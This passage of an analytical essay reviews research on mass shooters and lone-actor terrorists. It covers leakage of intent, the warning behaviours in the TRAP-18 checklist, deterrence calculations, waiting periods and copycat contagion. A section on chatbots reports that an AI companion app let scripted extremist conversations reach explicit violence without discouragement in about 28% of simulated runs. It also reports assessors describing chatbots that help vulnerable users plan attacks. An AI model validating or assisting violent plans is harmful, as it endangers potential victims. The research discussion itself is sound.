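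Attacks can still happen after people report warning signs to the authorities. Before a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the guardians he lived with had called the police twice about his guns, and a friend of his late mother had told the authorities she feared he was "a Columbine in the making".

### Is leakage a cry for help?

Peterson and colleagues tested two explanations for why attackers leak their plans. Attackers may want attention and fame, or they may be suicidal or desperate and half hope that somebody will step in. They used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with leakage while holding the others constant.

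Shooters who had been in counselling had seven times the odds of leaking (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 24.8), and those who had been suicidal before the shooting had 3.7 times the odds (1.0 to 13.6). Shooters driven partly by psychosis had lower odds. None of the fame-related factors was significantly associated with leakage after adjusting for the other factors. Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage is best understood as a cry for help. They worry that expelling or charging a person who leaks may deepen that person's crisis and teach others to keep quiet.

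The evidence for this reading is only suggestive. The confidence intervals are very wide, and only 12 of the 170 shooters had a clear fame-seeking motive, which is too few to rule out fame-seeking as an explanation. In a comparison without controls, shooters with an interest in past mass violence leaked more often than others (27 out of 40).

Record-keeping could also produce some of the association between counselling and leakage. When the researchers found no information on a shooter's mental health, they counted the answer as "no". Poorly documented shooters would therefore tend to appear as people who had neither been in counselling nor leaked, which would make the two seem linked. Counselling may also increase recorded leakage, because it gives a person more chances to say something alarming to someone who writes it down. The result for psychosis is harder to explain this way because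 it runs in the opposite direction.

Of the shooters who had been suicidal beforehand, 66% leaked, compared with 43% of those who intended to die in the attack. This also fits the cry-for-help reading, since a person who is still undecided may have more reason to tell someone than one who has made up his mind.

### Eight warning behaviours and the TRAP-18

Leakage is one of eight warning behaviours that Meloy and colleagues described in 2012:

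- pathway: researching, planning or preparing an attack
- fixation: a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, usually at the expense of work and relationships
- identification: seeing oneself as a warrior or as the successor to earlier attackers
- novel aggression: a first act of violence, unrelated to the target, that tests whether one is capable of it
- energy burst: a sudden increase in activity connected with the target
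- leakage: telling a third party of the intent
- last resort: a growing sense that time has run out and only violence is left
- direct threat: telling the target or the police

The warning signs are patterns of behaviour that can change from week to week, so an assessor can use them to judge whether someone is getting worse. A profile based on age or background can't show that.

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a checklist for lone-actor terrorism that combines the eight behaviours with ten longer-term characteristics. The ten characteristics include a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, dependence on an online community, and career failure. An assessor marks whether each item is present. The checklist is meant to help professionals decide which cases need active management and which need only monitoring. It does not produce a probability of attack.

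Validating such a checklist requires showing that different assessors score the same case alike and that the items relate to real danger. In 2016, Meloy and Gill applied the TRAP-18 to 111 lone-actor terrorists and found that 70% of them showed at least half of the items. This shows that the checklist describes known terrorists well, but not that it separates them from angry people who never attack. Terrorists who completed their attacks were less likely to have shown pathway behaviour than those the authorities stopped, perhaps because visible preparation got the others caught.

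A 2026 case study, *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, shows that a warning sign can be present but have no practical use. It applies the TRAP-18 to the 2018 attack in Pittsburgh and counts leakage as present because of a single post on the social network Gab, which the attacker published about a minute before he entered the synagogue. He had posted less than usual in the preceding week and nothing the day before. Under the stricter definition, which requires time to intervene, this post would not count. A simple count of attackers who leaked would include him alongside someone who had confided in a friend a month earlier.

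### The missing comparison group

Most of this research starts with known attackers and looks back. Silver and colleagues call theirs a purely descriptive study, with almost no comparisons to the general population or to other criminals. They found that the shooters had faced an average of 3.6 sources of serious stress, such as debt or conflict at work, in the year before the attack, but without a comparison we can't tell whether that is unusual.

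*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) set out to measure how common risk factors for terrorism are in the general population. It cites an earlier review that found 50 empirical articles on risk factors for violent extremism but only six studies with a control group. The study surveyed 2,108 people from the general population and compared their answers with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists.

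People may not admit to unpleasant views or experiences in a survey, so Clemmow and colleagues tried two methods. Some participants answered direct questions. Others saw a list of statements, one of them sensitive, and reported how many applied to them but not which. A control group saw the same list without the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who endorsed it. The indirect method produced lower estimates than direct questions, although the researchers had hoped for higher ones, and they judged direct questions more suitable.

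The terrorists showed attitudes that supported crime or violence more often than the general sample did, and had more contact with extremism. But stressful situations were recorded more often in the general sample. This casts doubt on stress as a warning sign, although the two sets of data are not fully comparable. Survey participants know about their own debts and family quarrels, but researchers studying from outside may never learn of a terrorist's. The participants also came from a paid online panel, which does not represent the whole population.

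No single factor predicted violent extremism. Warning signs can still be useful, but their value depends on how much more common they are among attackers than among everyone else, and nobody has measured this for most of them. They are more useful for assessing someone a worried parent or colleague has raised concerns about than for picking attackers out of a whole population. The Secret Service also presents threat assessment as a way to manage people who have caused concern, not as a way to predict who will attack.

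### When the listener is a chatbot

Whether a private chat counts as leakage depends on who can read it. If only the user sees the conversation, it resembles a diary. The Secret Service separates such material from communications that others had observed, and found that 40 attackers left journals, videos or notes that nobody had seen before the attack. A conversation with a model that runs on the user's own computer would usually belong in the same category.

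A chat becomes leakage once the company's systems flag it and an employee reads it. The user has then revealed their intent to a third party, intentionally or not, and there may be time to intervene. For example, Mother Jones reported in April that OpenAI employees had discussed the shooter's conversations about gun violence eight months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Most chats are an intermediate case, because a company could read them but never does.

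Mother Jones suggests that chatbots could increase leakage and the chances of spotting it, since some people describe their violent thoughts in long conversations. But normally only the chatbot company can see those conversations, whereas anyone who sees an alarming post on social media can report it. Business accounts may be even less visible. An industry source said they are often "a total blind spot", because AI companies generally promise not to examine their clients' data. One threat assessor described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots to the magazine, and said that most concerned possible workplace violence in the corporate sector.

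Even a company that reads a user's chats has only some of the relevant information. In the FBI study, people from an average of three groups, such as family, friends and co-workers, had noticed something about each shooter. Threat assessors try to combine these observations. A chat log may contain more of a user's private thoughts than any friend has heard, but it won't show whether he has just lost his job or bought a gun unless he mentions it.

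Software can help to sort such material, but the evidence for judging danger from text alone can be very thin. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025) propose tracking a person's statements over time for signs of extremism. They tested the idea on 839 quotations from Wikiquote, only 28 of which their raters had labelled as terrorist, and used politicians to represent the general public. Good accuracy on public quotations from 48 people is little evidence that the method would work on private chats in which users joke, write fiction or vent.

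An attacker may also confide in a chatbot instead of a friend who would have told someone. I know of no study that measures this, so it remains conjecture. The substitution would lead to deaths only if the attacker would otherwise have confided in a person willing to report it to someone able to stop him.

On the available evidence, the loss of warnings would probably be greatest among teenagers. Adult shooters leaked their intent about half the time, and in the FBI study nobody passed the leak on to the police. School attackers nearly always leak their intent, often to other young people, and most of the averted school plots were discovered because somebody spoke up. A teenager who tells only a chatbot may therefore remove the warning that has most often stopped school attacks.

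People may talk to chatbots in addition to their friends, rather than instead of them. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had posted worrying material on social media, and the local police already knew of other troubling behaviour. Earlier changes in technology are also mildly reassuring. Peterson and colleagues found leakage in 43% of mass shooters before 1999 and 49% from then until 2019, which is not a significant difference, so the spread of texting and social media does not seem to have made attackers less likely to reveal their plans. But those technologies, unlike chatbots, connected people with other people. A better test would compare attackers of similar age who did and did not confide in a chatbot, and count how many in each group also told a person.

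Besides reporting someone, friends may argue with him, offer support or persuade him to get treatment. A chatbot might do any of these things, or it might encourage him instead. A threat assessor in Vancouver told Mother Jones that she sees "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation and find a tool that also helps them plan. Another assessor, who has psychiatric expertise, said that getting technical answers makes insecure people feel powerful. Such accounts come from a handful of alarming cases, mostly through anonymous interviews, so they can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

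The simulation in *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* is more systematic but further from real life. In September 2025, its author played seven scripted extremists on one AI companion app with three companion personalities, and ran each combination three times. In about 28% of the 63 runs, the conversation reached explicit violence without the companion actively discouraging it. The companion usually pushed back against the far-right and incel characters, though sometimes by mocking them as weak. Because no real users took part, the experiment cannot show whether such replies make anyone more dangerous, or whether the same person would have found a more receptive listener elsewhere.

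## Why threats of punishment often fail, and what still works

Someone who has started to plan an attack can still give it up. A threat of punishment is meant to persuade them to do so by making the attack seem not worthwhile. Economists and criminologists have a standard calculation for when this should work, which also shows how a threat can fail completely or even make an attack more attractive.

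### The calculation

From the attacker's point of view, an attack is worth attempting if

qB − pS − C > 0

The chance of success is *q*, and *B* is what success is worth to him. The chance that the police catch him is *p*, *S* is how bad the punishment would be for him, and *C* is the effort of planning and preparing. Some attackers want everyone to know who they are. For them, getting caught brings a reward, so the calculation needs another term, *pN*, where *N* is the value of notoriety:

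qB + pN − pS − C > 0

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the logic.

| Attacker | q | B | p | S | N | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Expressive, wants notoriety | 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | +6 |
| The same expressive attacker, when capture is twice as likely | 0.5 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | +8 |
| The same expressive attacker, facing obstacles | 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

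The strategic attacker doesn't attack because his expected punishment (0.4 × 20 = 8) is larger than his expected gain (0.5 × 10 = 5). The expressive attacker doesn't care about punishment, so the attack is worth +6 to him. Doubling the chance of capture would lower the attack's value to −12 for the strategic attacker but raise it to +8 for the expressive attacker, because he would be more likely to become known.

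Obstacles can deter an expressive attacker when threats of punishment fail. If they cut his chance of success to 0.1 and raise the effort to 4, his result falls to −1. Both changes are needed in this example, because a lower chance of success alone leaves him at +2 and extra effort alone leaves him at +3. The same obstacles would lower the strategic attacker's result from −4 to −11. A defender who can't tell which kind of attacker he faces can therefore use obstacles against either.

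Most attackers don't seem to be after fame. The U.S. Secret Service found that motive in only 10 of the 173 mass attacks it studied. For an expressive attacker who doesn't want fame, the first set of numbers gives +4 whatever the chance of capture, so threatening him neither deters nor encourages him.

The letter *p* also combines two risks, and the difference between them matters for AI companies. The police may arrest an attacker after the attack or stop him before it. Someone who is indifferent to the first may care very much about the second, because he would lose his revenge as well as his freedom. In the formula, the risk of an early arrest belongs in *q*, the chance of success, and it can deter a person who expects to die.

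### What attackers expect to lose

What happened to past attackers is a rough guide to how often *S* is close to zero. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counted 20 US shootings in 2025 in which a gunman attacked random or symbolic victims in public. The FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States 2024* covers 25 shooters from that year.

| Source | Killed by police or bystanders | Suicide | Arrested |
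|---|---|---|---|
| Schildkraut and colleagues, 2025 (20 attackers) | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States 2024* (25 attackers) | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| U.S. Secret Service, 2016–2020 (173 attacks, one unclear) | 31 | 42 | 99 |

The attacker died in 42% to 60% of these attacks. The 60% figure comes from only 20 cases, so it may not reflect a real increase.

None of the 20 shooters in 2025 got away. Three fled, but the police caught two of them and the third killed himself. The chance of being identified for this kind of crime is already close to 100%, so governments can't make capture much more certain. These counts include only people who attacked despite that prospect, so nobody knows how many others it deterred.

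Attackers who die did not necessarily plan to. In 33 of the 173 attacks it studied, the Secret Service found statements or behaviour showing that the attacker did not expect to survive. This is probably an undercount, since it relies on open sources and some attackers tell nobody. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* cites a higher figure from research published in 2024, which found that 40.5% of people who carried out US mass shootings between 2000 and 2019 killed themselves or tried to, nearly double the share in the previous two decades.

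The same paper reports that between 2014 and 2021, mass shootings and suicides in the United States both peaked in midsummer and were rarest in midwinter. It cites this as support for the idea that many mass shootings are intended as final acts. I find the seasonal match less persuasive than the case records, because many other things also change in summer, including how many people gather outdoors.

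Other attackers expect to live and accept prison. The man who killed five people in a newsroom in Annapolis, Maryland, in 2018 bought a lifetime chess membership a few days earlier to prepare for prison. A student who shot 12 people at his high school, killing two, was partly curious about life in prison. Thirteen of the attackers in the Secret Service's study called 911 during or after the attack and identified themselves.

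But some do fear capture. One man shot and killed three people at the restaurant where he worked, then destroyed a computer that he wrongly believed held video of the killings. He later shot himself as the police closed in, survived, and went to prison. His case suggests that even an attacker who dreads prison may discount the threat of it to the extent that he thinks he can escape it by killing himself.

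Suicidal feelings can also lower the value a person places on not attacking. The formula sets that value at zero, which stands for carrying on as before. If carrying on seems unbearable, the value should be negative, and an attack looks better to him than the formula implies. If his life improves, he has more to gain from staying out of trouble and more to lose from prison, so an old threat may begin to work again.

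This is one argument for treating suicide prevention as violence prevention, but the two overlap only partly. *A Systematic Review Comparing the Pre-event Behaviours of Suicide by Mass Violence* (Williams, 2025) covers nine articles on mass attackers and eight on people who killed only themselves. Both groups were often isolated and hopeless. The mass attackers tended to blame other people, plan carefully and look for attention, while those who killed only themselves tended to blame themselves and act privately, often on impulse. The review is small and describes broad tendencies, so a counsellor can't use it to identify which suicidal clients are dangerous to others.

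### Armed guards in schools

An armed guard adds a risk of death for anyone who attacks a school, so guards are a useful test of whether that risk deters attackers. As described earlier, nearly three times as many people died per shooting where a guard was present, which looks like a dramatic failure. The adjusted ratio for deaths was 2.96 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 6.13). For injuries, Peterson and colleagues found a ratio of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.11), and that interval is compatible with anything from 31% fewer injuries to more than twice as many.

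The paper describes the presence of an armed officer as the factor most strongly associated with higher casualties after the use of assault rifles and submachine guns. Its results don't quite support that ranking, since the ratio for deaths was higher when the shooter had a handgun (4.85) than when the school had an armed officer.

The study also leaves out any students whom a guard deterred, which is a bigger problem with reading it as evidence that guards backfire. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten students are considering an attack. Eight are half-hearted and would kill one person each, and two are committed and would kill five each. Without guards, all ten attack and 18 people die, an average of 1.8 per attack. If guards deter six of the half-hearted students, the remaining four attacks kill 12 people, an average of 3. The guards have prevented a third of the deaths, but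 a study of completed attacks would find two-thirds more deaths per attack where guards were present.

Peterson and colleagues also had no data on the surrounding communities, so they could not adjust for the higher risk that may have led some schools to hire guards. Controlling for weapons could instead make guards look better than they are if some students bring deadlier guns because they expect to face a guard, since the adjustment would hide that part of the harm.

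A better design would compare schools that had shootings with similar schools that did not. *Protocol for a nationwide case-control study of firearm violence prevention tactics* outlines such a study and describes the effect of school security on shootings as largely untested. Even so, the share of schools with security cameras has risen from under 20% in 1999 to more than 80% now.

If armed guards do attract suicidal students, a locked door is a safer obstacle, because it makes the attack harder without giving them a chance to be killed by a guard.

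### Can someone who is willing to die be deterred?

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) argues against the view, held by many American officials and scholars after the attacks of September 2001, that deterrence is useless against terrorists. It disputes all three of their reasons: that terrorists are irrational, willing to die, and too hard to find for retaliation to work.

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that deterrence can work on opponents who are not perfectly rational, as long as their decisions respond enough to what they stand to gain or lose. It can also work without threatening the suicide bomber himself, because a large attack needs leaders, suppliers and funders, some of whom have a good deal to lose. States can also threaten a group's political goals. They cite a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, although it kept fighting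 in southern Lebanon.

Most of this doesn't help with a lone expressive attacker. He has no financier to deter, and if he wants to kill his classmates, the state has no partial concession to offer him. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is impossible when a terrorist is highly motivated and his preferences are exactly opposed to the state's. They thought few groups were like this, but it may be the normal case among people who attack schools and offices.

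Some of their argument carries over, especially on timing. They treat an attack as a long process, and propose that an attacker will give up when the risk of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit of success multiplied by its probability. That probability is usually lowest at the start. Someone willing to die in an attack that was sure to succeed may not begin one that will probably fail, so a small obstacle early on could achieve as much as a large one later. A lone actor is also easier to stop than a group in one respect, because no one will take his place if he is deterred.

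Trager and Zagorcheva think that deterrence by denial can work on every type of terrorist, including those no threat can influence. Critics point out that protecting some targets just sends attackers to others. The terrorists who bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, for example, chose them partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better protected. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that the defences worked, because the terrorists had to settle for targets they valued less.

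That reply is weaker for expressive attackers who would accept any crowd as a target. In 118 of the 173 attacks the Secret Service studied, the attacker targeted random people, sometimes because of their race, religion or sex. Protecting one shopping centre may not make the next one much less attractive to such an attacker. The reply holds better for the other 55 attacks, which had a specific target, because someone who hates a particular manager gains little from attacking a stranger.

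### How attackers respond to obstacles

In *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, Gill, Marchment and colleagues analysed more than 80 terrorist autobiographies and found that writers with very different ideologies had weighed security and risk throughout their planning. *Terrorist decision making*, a summary published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives examples. A loyalist gunman in Northern Ireland ruled out attacking a politician at home because the house was too well protected, and looked for a weaker point in the man's routine. Members of the IRA regularly cancelled operations when an army helicopter was overhead.

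How well security measures seemed to work had more influence than their presence. The man who bombed the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta had noticed hundreds of guards, but he gained confidence when he saw their checks lapse as the crowds grew. Getting away with small crimes also emboldened a former Canadian anarchist, who wrote that she stopped imagining a policeman behind every obstacle.

A large enough prize can outweigh a poor chance of success, as the formula predicts. The same loyalist gunman attacked a republican funeral in Belfast in 1988, with police and soldiers nearby. He put his odds at even or worse, but thought the risk was worth taking because he might kill the leaders of the republican movement. Obstacles can also change the form of violence. In another CREST guide, an IRA member recalls that better security made operations less frequent, but those that went ahead tended to be larger.

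Memoirs are a doubtful source on lone attackers who expect to die. Many of the writers belonged to organised groups, all of them lived long enough to write, and they may have wanted to look more careful than they were. But some evidence on lone actors points the same way. Gill (2019), in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, reports that 44.9% of one sample became more security-conscious as they planned, for example by using encryption, including 66.7% of jihadists and 18.2% of right-wing extremists. Those who did evidently wanted to avoid being stopped, whether or not they feared prison.

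The Annapolis gunman was ready to spend his life in prison, but he would not attack a place where he might fail. Three years before he attacked the newsroom, he considered attacking a courthouse and surveyed the building, then dropped the idea because of the police presence there. That presence protected the courthouse, but he later killed five people at the newsroom, which had no guards.

### Waiting periods and access to weapons

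If obstacles work, removing or delaying access to a weapon should save lives. The best evidence for this concerns suicide. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* finds strong evidence that a gun in the home raises the risk of dying by suicide. Attempts with a gun are fatal much more often than attempts by other common methods, so a person who can't get a gun is more likely to survive an attempt.

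The most striking result on homicide comes from Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*. A waiting period delays a buyer from receiving his gun, usually for two to seven days, because rage often passes in that time. Luca and colleagues used every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014 to compare how gun deaths changed in states that adopted such a law with how they changed elsewhere. After adjusting for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and other factors, they estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%.

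States choose their own laws, so something else might have changed when a state adopted a waiting period. Luca and colleagues therefore ran a second test on a federal law, the Brady Act, which imposed new waiting periods on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. The estimated drop in gun homicides was again 17%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that people who had to wait for a gun did not simply kill by other means.

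Later work is less encouraging. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effect of such laws from the fifth year after they began. For waiting periods and gun homicides, the ratio was 0.99 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.14), where 1 means no effect. That interval excludes a 17% cut, which would be a ratio of 0.83. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* also describes the evidence on homicide as limited.

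The evidence for an effect on gun suicides is somewhat stronger. A literature review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* calls it "moderate", although Luca and colleagues' own suicide result did not hold up once they allowed each state to follow its own trend. Waiting periods may well prevent some killings, but the 17% estimate looks optimistic.

Even if waiting periods for guns greatly reduced homicide in general, that would be weak evidence that they prevent planned attacks. A delay of a few days is most useful against sudden anger, and most of the active shooters the FBI studied whose planning time was known had planned for at least a week. The Secret Service could date when the attacker got a gun in 50 attacks. The attacker got it within a month of the attack in 19 of these, and on the same day in only three. A week's wait would have delayed some of the 19, though many might have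 attacked once it ended. It would also have given other people a few more days to notice warning signs.

A ban does not by itself remove a weapon. Of the 133 attackers who used guns in the Secret Service's study, federal law barred 38 from having them. Twelve attackers had previously lost a gun or a permit, or had been told to hand over a weapon, and nine of them still used guns in their attacks. Some had kept their guns or given them to a friend, and the authorities confiscated one man's guns twice and returned them both times.

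A single obstacle can also fail when an attacker can easily get around it. In 2016, a 20-year-old asked about guns in a shop and seemed annoyed that he would need a background check. The owner was suspicious and decided not to sell him one. Hours later, the young man killed five people in a department store with a relative's gun.

### Sorting the tools of AI governance

AI companies and governments have their own versions of these measures. The table applies the distinction between punishment and denial to them. Its conclusions are inferred from the evidence above, since none of these studies tested AI safeguards.

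| Tool | What it mainly relies on | Effect on a user who doesn't fear punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | Fear of prison | Little, unless the police can arrest him for an earlier step |
| Usage bans (rules against violent use) | Fear of losing the account | None as a threat, but closing the account takes the tool away |
| Logging and attribution | Fear that someone will trace him | None after an attack, but possibly large if someone reads the logs in time |
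| Identity checks | Fear that someone will trace him, plus some effort | A modest obstacle, mainly to opening a new account |
| Refusals | An obstacle | Depends on whether he can get the same help elsewhere |
| Delay | An obstacle | Depends on whether his resolve fades or somebody notices |
| Access limits | An obstacle | Works for as long as he cannot qualify or find another route |

Several tools can support either punishment or prevention, depending on when someone uses them. A chat log that police read after an attack can help them prove who did it. That prospect deters a fraudster but not a gunman who expects to die, and an attacker who wants notoriety might be glad that his conversations will become public. If staff read the same log a month earlier, they may be able to prevent the attack. For expressive attackers, nearly all the value of logging therefore comes from early review.

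Criminal law has a similar second use. The threat of a life sentence may not deter a would-be attacker, but a law against making threats or preparing an attack lets the police intervene before he carries it out. This takes away his opportunity, even if he never thinks about the penalty.

An account ban, like an order to surrender a gun, works only if it separates the user from the tool. Someone who can open another account within minutes loses very little. Identity checks make a ban harder to escape, but they add little protection against a first-time user who is willing to give his real name.

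Refusals by AI tools seem to be the purest form of denial, but they hinder an attacker only as much as the withheld help would have aided the attack. A user may also turn to another chatbot, which is much easier than replacing a gun, so Luca and colleagues' finding that killers did not switch methods is only partly reassuring. Trager and Zagorcheva's point about timing gives some reason for hope, because a refusal that barely slows a determined planner could matter more to someone who is still unsure.

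The CREST guide recommends making would-be attackers more afraid of detection, and hiding the details of security so that they can't be certain what will catch them. If a user believes that staff may read his chats, he might stop asking the AI for help, which would make an attack harder. But he might also stop revealing what he intends, and the company would lose that warning. Which effect matters more probably depends on how much practical help he was getting, with the loss of warning mattering more if he was getting very little.

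Companies still have reasons to threaten punishment. Obstacles burden everyone, including the novelist whose harmless question a chatbot refuses and the researcher who has to wait for access, while a threat of prosecution barely affects law-abiding users. It is also suited to deterring fraud and extortion. But it would be a mistake to count penalties, attribution and a strict usage policy as protection against attackers who expect to die that day.

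### Deterring the company instead

A company that runs a chatbot is much easier to deter than some of its users. It has money to lose, plans to stay in business, and employs people to calculate risks. Making the company liable for harm it could reasonably have prevented can therefore reduce how often chatbots help violent users, even if the law has no effect on the users themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million court judgment from 10% to 5%. The safeguard saves the company an expected $10 million a year, so it is worth buying even if the managers care only about profit. Trager and Zagorcheva give loosely similar advice to states, which is to threaten a terrorist network's financiers rather than its suicide bombers. But a financier usually means to help the attackers, whereas an AI company is more likely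 to be careless.

Liability has this effect only if a court can connect the harm to something the company did or failed to do. That is hard when the attacker could have found the same answer elsewhere, or when the chatbot only offered encouragement. Liability may also produce the wrong precautions. If a company pays for every attack it missed but nothing for the harmless users it refused or reported, it has a reason to refuse and report too many. If someone runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer can't read his chats or close his account, so a threat against the developer can only affect what it builds into the model or whether it releases it.

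## How attackers copy earlier attackers

Obstacles can stop a plan, but they don't explain where the plan came from. Some attackers take part of it from an earlier attack. The copycat effect covers any attack that an earlier one and its publicity made more likely or helped to shape. It can happen in at least three ways:

- News of an attack prompts another within days or weeks (short-term contagion).
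- Someone adopts a famous attack as a script, often years later.
- Someone joins an online group that celebrates attackers, and wants its admiration.

A study of one of these says little about the others, and much of the apparent disagreement among researchers comes from mixing them up.

### Short-term contagion

The data scientist Sherry Towers and her colleagues were among the first to measure short-term contagion, in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015). They used a self-exciting model, in which each event briefly raises the chance of another, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The expected number of attacks on a given day is

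N = N₀ + n × Σ w(d)

Here N₀ is the number of attacks expected without contagion, which the researchers estimated from a running average of the data. The sum runs over all earlier attacks, *d* is the number of days since each one, and *n* is the average number of new attacks that one attack triggers. The weight w(d) = e^(−(d−1)/T) − e^(−d/T) spreads those new attacks over the following days, most of them early, with an average delay of about *T* days.

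| US attacks | Number | New attacks per attack, *n* (95% interval) | Average delay, *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with guns (four or more dead) | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13 days |
| Mass killings without guns | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 12 days |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 13 days |
| Shootings with three or more people shot but at most three dead | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 days |

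For all 232 mass killings, *n* was 0.28 and *T* was 13.3 days. The killings came about 12.5 days apart on average, or 0.08 a day. If contagion accounts for 28% of them, the rate without it is about 0.057 a day, and it rises by roughly a third, to about 0.078, on the day after a killing. Even at that rate, more than nine days out of ten would pass without a mass killing. The 13 days are an average, and about a third of the triggered killings would come more than two weeks after the killing that triggered them.

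The researchers suspected that news coverage spreads the effect. Attacks close together in time were no closer together geographically, which fits a national influence better than a local one. But the researchers never tested coverage directly, as The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, points out.

They found no significant contagion for the smaller shootings and suggested that these are too common to cause a sensation. But the estimate for smaller shootings is about as large as the one for mass killings, only less certain, so it doesn't show that smaller shootings are less contagious.

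In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek examined the same 232 killings and found no short-term contagion. They generated 500 random sets of dates, and the real killings clustered no more than the random dates did. They also compared killings that received different amounts of public attention and again found no effect.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*. Lankford and Tomek had counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. Random timing predicts 69%, and the contagion model predicts only slightly more, 71%, because the extra killings in the first few days are followed by a relative shortage after about a week. The real figure was 71%, but with so few killings a two-point gap can't separate the two explanations. The contagion model fitted better in a day-by-day comparison,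 and also for 102 killings between 2014 and October 2017 that the researchers had not used to build it.

This is a good answer to the 14-day test, but it doesn't address Lankford and Tomek's comparison by public attention. The rival model in the reply is also easy to beat because it assumes a constant rate, so anything that makes killings cluster would count against it, including the tendency of mass killings to happen on Saturdays.

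Later tests have mostly found little evidence of contagion. *Random Acts of Violence?* covers 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016 and reports that, within categories such as family killings and public killings, the time since the last killing did not seem to help predict when the next would come. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on media influence, cites work by Fox and colleagues, who found that shootings increase news coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) reports that *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion among public mass killings, but some evidence of a subtle effect.

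The choice of data matters a great deal. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) estimates from the data how fast the contagion effect fades, and applies the same method to four lists of US mass shootings.

| List | What it counts | Shootings | New attacks per attack | Share of those within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | Three or more shot | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
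| Stanford, 1999–2016 | Three or more shot | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | Four or more shot | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | Three or more killed (four or more in earlier years) | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

These estimates are probably too high. Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant background rate, so a general rise in shootings can look like contagion in their results. The Gun Violence Archive also includes gang violence, where one shooting may lead to another through retaliation rather than imitation.

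Diouane and Silver's own study has a similar weakness. They used 200 public mass shootings between 1966 and 2024 to test whether one shooter's fate influences the next one's. By their estimate, each shooting whose attacker left the scene alive triggered an average of 0.34 later ones in which the attacker died at the scene (95% interval 0.09 to 0.81), with a typical delay of 20 days. They suggest this is because trials and investigations keep survivors in the news for longer. But their model allows only positive effects, so its intervals can never include zero. When they analysed the years since 2000 separately, the estimate fell to 0.25 and the delay to about four days.

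To settle the dispute, researchers would need to agree on one list of attacks, allow for changes in the background rate, and publish predictions before the next few years of data arrive. To test whether news coverage causes later attacks, they could compare what happened after attacks that dominated the headlines with what happened after similar attacks that got less coverage because of a bigger story.

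Even a clear cluster of attacks would not show that news of one attack increases the total number. Many attackers plan for a week or more, so the news may mainly prompt people who were already preparing. If it makes them act sooner, attacks will cluster without becoming more numerous. On present evidence, short-term contagion is plausible but probably modest.

### Copying an attack from years before

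A model that assumes a two-week delay can't detect imitation that takes years. In a 2024 study described by PsyPost, the criminologists Adam Lankford and Jason Silva examined 205 mass shooters with a documented role model, such as one named in a manifesto. Nearly 80% attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. Attacks may therefore hardly cluster from week to week even though many attackers are imitating someone.

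Lankford and Silva also compared the real pairs with 2,000 simulated matches between copycats and random attackers. In the real pairs, copycats were nearly three times as likely to choose the same type of location as their role model, and 39% more likely to meet the same end (suicide, death in a confrontation with police, or arrest). They also tended to be the same age, sex and race as their role model.

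People can't copy a role model's age, so they probably choose role models who already resemble them. That may also explain some of the similarity in targets. A teenager who hates his school might both admire a school attacker and attack a school, even if the admiration added nothing to the plan. The study also found that copycats killed ten fewer people on average than their role models. Attackers become famous partly because they killed many people, so most other attackers will have killed fewer. This explanation is simpler than the one PsyPost mentions, that attacks may become less intense when copied.

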